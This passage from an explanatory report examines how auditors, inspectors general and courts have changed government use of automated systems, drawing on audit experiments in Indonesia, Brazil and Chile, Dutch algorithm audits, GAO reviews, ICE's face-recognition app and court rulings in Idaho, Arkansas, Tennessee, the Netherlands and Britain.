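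Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer more discretion. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must comply with the law and government-wide policy, which should prevent the officer from waiving M-25-21's requirements, but the officer also decides whether a waiver complies. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the officer can lift the surveillance ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent review by privacy or civil rights staff.

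The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline. In September, its inspector general concluded that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact, although managers had said it was not, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

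## What do auditors and inspectors general change?

The Small Business Administration's managers were free to go on disagreeing with their inspector general about the fraud-detection pilot, because auditors normally cannot order a department to switch off a system or fine it for keeping one. They can obtain records, interview staff, publish what they find, recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. (Chile's national comptroller can go further than most and open a formal investigation, which may end in disciplinary proceedings or repayment.)

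An audit changes conduct only if officials worry about what auditors will find, or if someone with more power reads the report and acts on it. In Indonesia, Brazil and Chile, economists have tested how often that happens. They studied road building and public spending, not software, but their evidence is stronger than the evidence on fines because the bodies to be audited were chosen partly by chance, or something close to it.

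### Missing money in Indonesian villages

In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on Java were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Each project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly selected 283 villages, in groups, and told them before building began that they were certain to be audited.

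Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken counted the gap between this estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. The gap fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, a reduction of almost a third.

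That is a large effect, but the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold. In Becker's formula, p is the chance of punishment, and an audit is only the first step towards it. It helps to split p into three parts:

p = a × d × s

An official's chance of being punished is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the auditors find wrongdoing they can prove, times the chance that somebody then punishes it. Olken raised the first from 4% to 100% but did not change the other two. If those are 10% and 50% (invented figures), an official certain to be audited still has only a 5% chance of punishment. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and the auditors hardly ever had enough evidence to prosecute.

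The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and Olken thought the shame of this mattered more to officials than the remote chance of a criminal case. Some officials also seem to have changed how they profited from the projects, because the audited projects gave more jobs to officials' relatives.

The audits paid for themselves. Each cost about $335, or $366 with the villagers' time, and prevented about $468 of theft.

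Olken also tried a cheaper method, inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, and wages were the smaller part of the cost. Workers knew whether they had been paid, but few people had a reason to count lorryloads of gravel. People on benefits are in a similar position with an automated system. They notice when a payment stops, but they cannot see that software has raised their risk score because of their nationality, whereas an auditor with access to the system can.

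### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two checking how the municipality used federal money. The comptroller then publishes the report online and sends it to the police, prosecutors, courts and local legislature.

By 2015, Brazil's audit lottery had picked some municipalities more than once, which allowed a fair comparison between those facing their first audit and those that had been audited before. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. An earlier audit also raised the likelihood of legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, by 20%. That increase is small in absolute terms, because only about 3% of municipalities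 in the comparison group faced legal action, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

The economists attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of prosecution. They used a model of a mayor's choices to separate this from three other possible explanations: voters replaced corrupt mayors, more honest candidates stood for office, or mayors feared losing the next election. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the "legal" category includes damage to a mayor's reputation outside elections. But J-PAL adds that this effect was largely concentrated in municipalities with a judicial district, where one would expect mayors to take the threat of prosecution seriously.

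The result fits poorly with Levinson's view that officials respond mainly to votes, because Brazilian mayors apparently responded more to the risk of legal trouble. That risk threatened them personally, which a payment from the public treasury would not.

Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities, but evidently only where local media could spread the news. When auditors visited a neighbour, a municipality's own corruption fell by 7.5% where there was a local AM radio station and by 10.4% where there was local television. J-PAL reports no such effect in places without local media.

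Avis and colleagues found no evidence that audits reduced mismanagement, such as misfiled documents and badly stored supplies, which they counted separately from corruption. This is the most important result for automated systems, because most failures in government software look more like mismanagement than theft. For example, nobody at Britain's Home Office gained when its border watch-list system left staff with no proper way to correct errors. A mayor can choose to stop stealing, but a department that has never tested its software needs money and skilled staff before it can start.

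Some evidence points the other way. In May 2009 the Brazilian comptroller warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, researchers found that the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. This measure counts both carelessness and crime, so it does not show that the warning made anyone more careful. But a year's notice, unlike a surprise visit, gives a willing manager time to fix problems.

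### How Chilean auditors discouraged competition

Public bodies in Chile can buy through an open auction, in which any qualified firm may bid, or directly from a supplier they choose. The government wanted more auctions, but its audits led public bodies to hold fewer of them.

In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller ranked medium-risk bodies by a score for size and importance, and those above certain cutoffs were more likely to be audited. The bodies did not know about the score, so those just above a cutoff should closely resemble those just below it. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) used this in *Distortion by Audit* to measure how audits affected purchasing. Crossing a cutoff raised the share of bodies audited by 16 to 19 percentage points. It lowered the share of spending that went through auctions by 7 to 9 points and raised the share of direct contracts by 6 to 8. The effect of an actual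 audit must be larger, since crossing a cutoff led to an audit for fewer than one in five bodies, but the data are too noisy to say how much larger.

Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies. Buyers replaced auctions that had more than three bidders with contracts based on a single quote, and existing suppliers won more often.

The cause was the auditors' checklist. It had 53 possible checks aimed especially at auctions and four to seven for a direct contract. In a later set of audits, where the comptroller recorded every check, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many recorded infractions. Audited officials could see that auctions, the procedure the government preferred, were what got them into trouble. Formal penalties were rare, but officials had to explain their mistakes to their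 superiors. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income.

In Chile, officials chose the procedure for each purchase and therefore had some control over how much the auditors would check. Indonesian officials, however, could not switch to a project that was harder to audit, because Olken announced the audits after each village had settled on its project and budget.

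US agencies face a similar choice when they decide whether an AI system is high-impact. An auditor who mechanically checked the seven practices in M-25-21 would give agencies one more reason to avoid the label. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors can prevent this by looking hardest at officials' reasons for choosing the procedure with fewer requirements, or by sampling more of those cases. The Small Business Administration's inspector general did roughly that with the fraud-detection pilot.

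### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements to audit its algorithms against, so in 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit drew one up with the organisations that would have to meet it. The court then audited nine algorithms, some of them simple, in use at nine organisations. In May 2022 it reported that six had failed to meet the requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problems |
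|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | None |
| Fine-collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | None |
| Benefits office | Awards rent benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Weak IT controls |
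| Enterprise agency | Decides on pandemic support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for foreigners who are already registered | No agreement on who was responsible for what in outsourced work |
| Identity-data office | Judges the quality of passport photographs | The same, and no way to verify the results independently |

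IT controls are ordinary safeguards that limit who can open or change a system. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. These controls matter because government systems can handle large sums. The rules behind rent benefit, for example, belong to a system that calculates €15.8 billion of benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer.

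The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined algorithms chosen because they affected many people or seemed likely to go wrong. Six of the nine failed, but that is not the failure rate for Dutch government algorithms in general.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, but the auditors called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The identity-data office was more accommodating. In a reply published by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), it said it had already ensured that its supplier could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. This would not show whether the algorithm judges everyone's photograph equally well, which was the auditors' worry about discrimination. The office added that nobody had complained, but people whose photographs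 are rejected have no way of knowing that other people's pass more easily.

The office also warned that stopping the algorithm would hurt people, because someone whose photograph does not meet international standards can have trouble at a border. The auditors accepted that stopping an algorithm can cause problems. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using a different algorithm, for assessing applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

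More than two years later, in a letter to parliament (*Brief van de Algemene Rekenkamer*, 2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit rated the migration algorithm's remaining risk as "high" and said it was examining the algorithm again. It had meanwhile found weak IT controls in a second algorithm, which processes travellers' data for border checks. For that algorithm too, ministers still had to agree on who was responsible for what.

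Auditors can examine only a few of the AI systems that governments use. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* took stock of AI at 70 government organisations. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that it found 433 systems in use or tested, of which about half had not had a proper risk assessment and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The auditors examine three algorithms a year in their annual audit, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate they would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems then in regular use. For most systems the chance of being audited in a given year is close to zero, so the deterrent has to come from the few cases that other departments hear about.

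### What a second visit achieves

Dutch auditors recheck known flaws every year, and one case at the Justice Ministry suggests that this can get a department to act after it has ignored its own staff. Courts sometimes convict a person under the wrong name, which can leave an innocent person with a criminal record. The agency that keeps the criminal-justice database had been asking the ministry since 2012 how to handle such cases. By 2024 the agency had at least 867 of them on a waiting list.

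The auditors then classed the lack of rules for these cases as a serious flaw. Within about a year the ministry had a programme director, a legal analysis and a set of rules, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its audit of the ministry for 2025. Thirteen years of internal requests had not achieved this, so the change was probably due in large part to the audit. Four cases that current and former staff brought to light in 2025 may also have contributed. In two of them, police had detained the wrong person.

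The auditors downgraded the flaw but did not close it, because the ministry had not fully resolved a single case by the end of 2025. Part of the problem is that software copies name changes from the population and migration registers straight into the criminal-justice database, and staff check them only afterwards. By then prosecutors and courts can already see a name that may be wrong. The agency decided to keep this arrangement without analysing how it could affect the people concerned.

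The same audit shows why someone has to check a department's claim that it has fixed a system. Auditors had found that prosecutors often failed to give crime victims information the victims were entitled to. The minister replied that the prosecutors' case software had already been changed. When the auditors checked again in autumn 2025, the software still did not always work properly, and in early 2026 it did not always produce every document prosecutors had to send.

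In June 2025, parliament had tried to add pressure by attaching conditions to its approval of the ministry's accounts, including a concrete plan for informing victims. The minister sent only an update on the process, so even the threat of withholding approval did not produce the plan.

### Recommendations that stay open

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, publishes the status of each recommendation it makes. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. GAO made 35 recommendations. Of the first 23 on the list, it had marked three as implemented by July 2024, and 20 were still open.

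Even these three recommendations are weak evidence that the audit changed anything. The White House budget office disagreed with one, and GAO closed it because a presidential order issued before the report had already fulfilled it. The other two concerned job-rotation schemes for federal staff, and the personnel office said at the time of the report that it had finished or nearly finished that work.

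Seven months is a short time, and several agencies had promised to finish by the end of 2024 or soon after. Most had also agreed with GAO's recommendations, though an agency can agree without acting on them.

GAO checks an agency's work before closing a recommendation. Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as proof that it had corrected the list, but GAO found remaining gaps and kept the recommendation open.

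The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that officials could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories, because staff had left and nobody had kept records. The audit may have hastened publication, since the auditors were reviewing the agency's reporting around that time, but the White House's annual demand for inventories may also have done so.

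GAO recommended written procedures, so that the next inventory would not depend on which staff were there, and the agency agreed. The missing inventory is the kind of mismanagement that audits in Brazil did not reduce. No official gained from it or risked prosecution for it, so the most serious consequence anyone at the agency faced was probably another visit from GAO.

### An inspector general and a face-recognition app

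Auditors in the Indonesian and Brazilian studies worked for the national governments and checked villages and municipalities, which could do little to keep them out. An inspector general works inside the department, whose head may be responsible for the system under audit. That can make a large difference, as it did at Homeland Security.

ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. According to a February 2025 privacy analysis, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), people could not decline to be scanned. The department would keep the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they matched nobody in its records, and agents could use the app on citizens. The public learned about the app from a leaked email in June 2025.

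According to records that WIRED examined, the department approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. Both were internal checks that might have delayed the app. In September 2025, nine senators asked ICE to stop using it. By February 2026, ICE had used it about 100,000 times, and WIRED reported that the app could not reliably verify who a person was.

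On 4 February the department's inspector general announced an audit of biometric and personal data. In a letter to two senators, Cuffari (2026) wrote that it would examine how the department obtains such data for immigration enforcement and whether it manages, shares and secures the data lawfully. The audit does not single out Mobile Fortify, but the app's photographs and fingerprints are the kind of data it covers.

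Within days, the department's general counsel, James Percival, asked on behalf of then-Secretary Kristi Noem for a list of all open investigations. Federal law lets the secretary forbid an investigation for reasons such as national security. Percival said that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt one, and that Noem needed the list to judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), Senator Tammy Duckworth said that Percival had repeatedly reminded the inspector general's office of this power unprompted, although no secretary had ever used it.

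A power of this kind can have an effect without being used, if an inspector general avoids subjects that might provoke the secretary. Duckworth suspected this, and blamed the reminders for the office's "odd inaction" on the use of force by immigration agents. The evidence is mixed. Duckworth is a political opponent of the administration and was describing a private meeting. The reminders also did not stop the inspector general from announcing eight reviews that week, including one of how ICE investigates allegations of excessive force.

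Audits are easier to start than to finish, though. On 2 March Cuffari wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work for months. His letter listed ten investigations in which leaders had withheld records or set restrictive conditions on access. The department had also cut off the office's long-standing access to several databases, including one that ICE uses for enforcement. Percival had written that telling Congress about such concerns would be in "bad faith". A Senate committee opened an inquiry into the allegations.

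A secretary who forbids an audit sets a in the formula to zero, and everyone can see who did it. Withholding records instead lowers d, the chance that auditors can prove anything, and attracts much less attention. An auditor who has to rely on the department's own account can also be misled, as Australia's Ombudsman was over Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from people on benefits.

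The inspector general's office was also vulnerable to funding gaps. By April the partial government shutdown had left it without funding, and it paused about 85% of its audits and reviews. Staff on criminal cases kept working without pay. In June the office announced two new reviews, on deaths in detention and the use of force, so it could evidently take on new work again.

The tracking project's chronology, which runs to late June 2026, lists no findings from the biometric audit. Without them, the public can rely only on the department's own inventory entries.

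ICE went ahead with plans to give local police a face-recognition app without waiting for the auditors, as a further privacy analysis revealed in June. The app is probably Mobile Fortify under another name. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that more than 1,000 state and local forces could receive it, and that it is unclear whether anyone could audit the data they collect or challenge a false match.

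## What have court rulings changed in government use of automated systems?

Judges can order government bodies to make changes that auditors can only recommend. But they rule only on the cases people bring and the arguments lawyers make, and a claimant who wins may get only a declaration that the government broke the law.

Between 2016 and 2024, judges in five disputes ruled against government bodies over automated systems.

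| Case | What the judges objected to | What they ordered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho, 2016 | An unreliable formula for disabled people's care budgets, and budget cuts without proper explanations | Four repair plans within 90 days (an earlier order had already frozen budgets) | The state still had no replacement in January 2026 |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas, 2017 | A switch from nurses' assessments to an algorithm, under a rule that was probably invalid | A temporary ban on cutting the claimants' care hours | The state's Supreme Court upheld the ban |
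| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | A fraud-detection law that did not strike a fair balance with privacy | A declaration that the law was not binding | The government did not appeal |
| *Bridges*, Wales, 2020 | Live face recognition without clear limits on whom police looked for and where | A ruling that this use was unlawful | London's police wrote detailed rules and won a similar case in 2026 |
| *A.M.C. v. Smith*, Tennessee, 2024 | Software errors, misleading letters and refused hearings in a health programme | No repairs at first, because the two sides had to try mediation | The case was apparently still open in August 2025 |

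The judges in these cases objected to the governments' methods but did not reject their aims, so each government could repair or replace its system and carry on.

### A declaration about one Dutch system

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let Dutch public bodies combine their data to look for people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

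Accounts of the order differ. Privacy First, a campaign group and one of the claimants, says the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis immediately. Dommering (2020), in *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*, describes a narrower ruling that declared the SyRI legislation not binding. Without that legislation the government had no legal basis for SyRI, but such a declaration does not prevent parliament from passing a better law for a similar system.

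The judges accepted that looking for fraud met a "pressing social need", as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports, but found that the legislation did not balance this aim fairly against people's privacy. The lack of transparency about SyRI was a major factor in their decision.

The government did not appeal, which made the ruling final. It may have given up little by accepting the ruling. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Privacy First has an interest in saying so, but if this is true, the lawsuit changed conduct before the court ruled.

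The declaration in the SyRI ruling did not affect other risk models. The benefits office's childcare model, for example, ran for another five months. The judges' reasoning about secrecy and privacy may well have applied to that model too, but a ruling on one system changes another only if the deployer chooses to act on it or somebody sues again.

### British police wrote better rules

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. When the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of the technology in 2020, one of its main objections was that the force had no clear criteria for who could be on the list or where officers could use the cameras, which a police force can fix by writing clear criteria.

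In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software in London matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The force adopted a new policy that September. Thompson challenged it together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

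They lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the policy allows face recognition in only three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people
- to protect major events or critical infrastructure
- where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be

It also has detailed rules on who can go on a watchlist. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest.

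The claimants argued that these limits were weaker than they looked because the force could use "operational experience" to decide what counts as a crime hotspot. The judges interpreted the phrase as the experience of the force as a whole, applied alongside crime data, not an individual officer's hunch. They also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since 2020.

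The new policy no longer lets officers scan a busy street just because it is busy, and a court can hold the force to that. But the judges were asked only whether the policy met a legal standard, not how often the software makes mistakes or whether officers follow the policy. Clearer watchlist criteria would not have helped Thompson much, since his brother was on the list and the software confused the two men.

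The ruling was limited partly because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its duty to consider equality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points to significant questions that this narrow challenge left unanswered. The dispute may continue, as Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the claimants were set to appeal their defeat.

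### Was the fault in the procedure or the purpose?

A ruling against a government is procedural if the government may do the same thing again in a better way, and substantive if the law forbids the thing itself. A ruling that police may never scan the faces of peaceful demonstrators would be substantive. *Bridges* was largely procedural, at least on watchlists and locations, because police could comply by adopting better rules. The Dutch judges came closer to a substantive ruling when they weighed SyRI's benefits against the loss of privacy, but they left room for another law with the same aim.

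A government body that loses on procedural grounds can still end up dropping its system if fixing the procedure takes more work than the system is worth. The Metropolitan Police had to write a policy and get senior officers to authorise deployments, which is easy for a large force that wants to keep its cameras. Idaho needed better data, a new way to assess people, regular tests and somebody to help each person appeal, and it had still not finished after more than a decade in court.

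### Idaho froze the budgets first

Idaho caps its yearly spending on care for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. They qualify for institutional care but live at home or in the community, and Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for their support.

An assessor ticks boxes about a person's needs, such as how much help they require with eating or using the toilet. A spreadsheet then starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts money for each answer. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho gives the example of a woman whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. The state had derived this fixed formula from past records, and the software did not keep learning.

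In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. Richard Eppink, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, heard from people who had lost 20 or 30%. When he asked how the state had calculated the new figures, it told him the formula was a trade secret (Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*). The state later offered to show the claimants the formula if they promised to keep it secret, according to the Associated Press (2016), but they refused.

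The judge issued an injunction long before anyone had settled what was wrong with the formula. It restored the claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011 and prohibited further cuts until the state could explain them properly. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) extended this protection to everyone in the programme.

Once the claimants' experts had the formula and its data, they found that it rested on very poor records. The state had started with 3,512 and immediately discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Others had identity numbers that matched nobody or lacked payment data, and one gave a person's budget as $24 million. In the end the software could use only 733 records, about one in five. (The judge put the unused share at 66%, which seems to leave out the 1,300 discarded at the start.)

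The state's own staff estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15% of people too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but nobody had checked the actual number. Before the state abolished manual reviews of disputed budgets, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The reviews had therefore been correcting many budgets, though 62% isn't the formula's error rate, because people whose budgets were adequate had little reason to ask for a review.

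In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to take people's benefits arbitrarily, in breach of the constitutional right to due process. The state had 90 days to submit four plans:

1. Let people see the assessment booklet and use it as evidence in an appeal.
2. Make sure that each person has a competent helper before the state confirms a cut.
3. Define the "health and safety" test that people must pass to get a larger budget.
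4. Improve the formula and test it regularly.

The judge ruled against Idaho's method of setting budget limits, but he refused to rule out the limits themselves. The claimants had argued that the limits discriminated against them. He replied that every state benefit comes with a limit on spending.

### The replacement never arrived

The two sides settled, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new budget system, with a target of 2019. When it missed that target, the judge set a deadline of June 2022, and Idaho missed that as well.

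One obstacle was another secret document, the user's manual for a commercial assessment called the SIS-A. The state had chosen the assessment with advice from a working group that included the claimants' own lawyers, but the lawyers didn't ask for the manual until 2021. The state was willing to share it, but the publisher refused. The judge who heard this dispute ruled for the claimants in 2023. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) describes several solutions the judge suggested. The publisher could agree to release the manual under conditions, independent assessors with access to it could help people challenge their results, or the state could find a tool with less secrecy around it.

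The publisher stopped working with Idaho. Although a court can forbid a state to base its decisions on a manual nobody is allowed to read, it can't easily make an outside company keep selling to that state. Idaho could have avoided much of this if, before choosing the tool, it had asked for the right to disclose the manual, though the claimants' lawyers hadn't thought of that either.

In January 2026, the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). By then, the judge had appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties and reports to the court, and had found the state in contempt.

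Idaho's budget freeze has been much more successful than the effort to repair its system. While the state works on a new system, each person's budget stays at the highest level that person has had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state pays for these higher budgets during the delay, whereas Ireland's welfare department gained from every month of delay.

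That should have given Idaho a reason to hurry. Since it still took so long, reluctance was probably not the only problem. Building a fair way to calculate a new budget is much harder than leaving the old one alone. The judge thought the state had made serious efforts, although he faulted it for postponing the launch in 2022 without asking him for more time.

The freeze on budgets also doesn't stop the state from cutting what providers are paid. In 2026 lawmakers cut the pay of providers who support disabled people at home by $21.8 million for the next financial year. Some of them argued that the state had raised this pay in 2022 partly for new services and a budget tool that never came, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Supporters of the cut pointed out that rates would still be 33% higher than four years earlier, while a provider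 warned that some firms would close. If she is right, some people will keep their budgets but struggle to find a provider.

### Tennessee: a win without an order

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced TEDS, an automated eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte operates (Grusin and Edwards, 2024, *Case Explainer*). A year later, 35 children and adults who had lost their coverage sued.

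Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that programming errors and design defects had caused TennCare to end people's coverage without considering every category in which they might qualify. In its letters to them, TennCare said it had considered every category. It justified the decision by citing a 95-page set of regulations, which gave people little help in finding the mistake.

In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described further obstacles for people who wanted to challenge a decision. TennCare granted a hearing only if it accepted that there was a "valid factual dispute", and it did not reopen a case just because someone said that the letter had never arrived. TennCare's internal systems held the wrong address for one father, Mr Cottle, whose address was often confused with a similar one. When the mistake came to light, a call-centre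 worker steered him towards a new application for his daughter instead of offering an appeal.

The claimants won at least in part on 10 of 15 questions. But the trial covered only whether TennCare had broken the law, and Crenshaw left the remedy for later. The two sides first had to attempt mediation in person twice, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. If mediation failed, he would hold a hearing on an injunction.

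In September 2024, the judge confirmed in the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that his ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. TennCare therefore could not delay by appealing, but it also had no order to obey. Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation*, a list by one of the groups that brought the case, includes news from August 2025 and still lists the lawsuit as ongoing.

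TennCare had corrected some of the software errors before the ruling, although Judge Crenshaw found that it "sat on its hands for months" first. It had not fixed the underlying problems with its letters and appeals. The lawsuit may have contributed to the software repairs, but TennCare also had a practical reason to make them, because wrongly ending people's coverage leads to complaints and extra work.

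The claimants asked for TennCare to restore cover to everyone in the class who lacked it until it had properly checked their eligibility, and to tell people how to apply to the state for benefits they had missed. They did not ask for damages. Their proposed remedy would go much further than Michigan's settlement over its fraud software, which paid about one in thirteen of the people affected. Judge Crenshaw postponed deciding whether Tennessee could afford an injunction, but he ended his ruling with a Supreme Court quotation saying, in effect, that a government cannot deny constitutional rights to save money.

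Court supervision can work. An earlier lawsuit against TennCare concerned health care for 500,000 children, not software. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represented the children, says the two sides agreed on a detailed plan, and the court found that the programme complied after a decade of monitoring by the centre and oversight by a special master. A decade is a long time for a child who needs treatment, but the outcome means that Idaho's long delay doesn't prove courts can't reform a large agency.

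### Sixteen claimants or everyone?

The order in Arkansas protected fewer people than the one in Idaho. The state's Department of Human Services had used an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of help at home people with severe physical disabilities would get. The people who sued said they lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

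A judge temporarily barred the department from reducing the claimants' hours, and the state's Supreme Court agreed that the claimants were likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge could act quickly because the order did not require settling the whole case first. According to Justia, though, the order covered only the people who had sued.

In Idaho, by contrast, 16 people represented about 3,600. If the judge had protected only those 16, the state could have taken them out of the spreadsheet and calculated everyone else's budget as before. Making a few exceptions in an automated system is easy, so an agency that has to make only a few has little reason to repair the system.

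This problem became more important in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*. Several federal judges had blocked the president's order restricting birthright citizenship nationwide. The majority held that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the case. A judge may still give the claimants complete relief, even if others also benefit. The ruling does not apply to state courts, and it did not decide whether federal judges can set aside an agency's unlawful rule for everyone.

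Class actions remain available if a judge finds that class members share common legal questions. They suit disputes over automated systems fairly well because the same formula and standard letter affect thousands of people. The Idaho and Tennessee cases were both class actions, so *CASA* would not have prevented an order covering every class member.

But getting a class approved takes time, and it can limit what a judge is able to fix. In Tennessee, Crenshaw approved the class, and the 15 questions it could raise, more than two years after the lawsuit began. One was whether TennCare had any system for helping disabled people who needed special arrangements. He found that it had one, "even if in name only", and that it needed an overhaul. He still had to rule for TennCare, because the question covered only whether a system existed. He could not rewrite the question after the trial, since disabled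 people's needs differ too much for a single ruling to cover everyone.

### Do courts act too late, and do they know enough?

The slowness of courts is a good argument against leaving these disputes to judges. Tennessee's software had been running for more than five years when Judge Crenshaw ruled against it, while someone who loses health cover may need treatment within days.

The best remedy is a temporary order. Judges in Arkansas and Idaho stopped cuts to care early and examined the details afterwards. Such an order will cost the state money because some people will get more than they should. But the state can usually absorb that cost, and going without care may cause harm that later payments can't undo.

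The objection about expertise is that judges know law, not statistics or software, and cannot redesign a care programme. After 13 years on the case, the judge in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) largely agreed, writing that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". He rejected the claimants' proposal for new temporary budget rules partly because he thought it would delay the permanent solution.

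A judge can discover that a formula is bad without being a statistician. The Idaho claimants used their right to documents and sworn testimony, and hired experts to explain the material. Those experts found out more about the formula than the department that used it. Eppink asked one official after another how an assessment turned into a dollar figure, and each named somebody else who supposedly knew. He concluded that nobody in the programme fully understood the formula.

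The public also gained access when the US District Court for the District of Idaho declared a right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas and data (*Partial Declaratory Judgment*, 2016). A department that withholds records a court has ordered it to produce risks punishment for contempt, whereas Homeland Security could shut its inspector general out of databases.

Eppink guessed that testing the formula had cost about $50,000. In 2016 the judge made the state pay the claimants roughly $400,000 for their lawyers' work up to that point. A state that expects its formula to be examined in court would save money by testing it first. Eppink doubted that agencies would test their formulas without the threat of a lawsuit, and few claimants can find lawyers willing to work for years before they get paid.

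Courts do not always examine how the software works. The British judges refused to admit expert reports about how widely police could use face recognition and how well it worked, because the case was about whether the policy was clear enough. In Houston, teachers challenged their school district's use of a secret algorithm to score them. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) let part of their case continue, but noted that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had allowed judges to use a computerised risk score in sentencing, as long as it was not the deciding factor.

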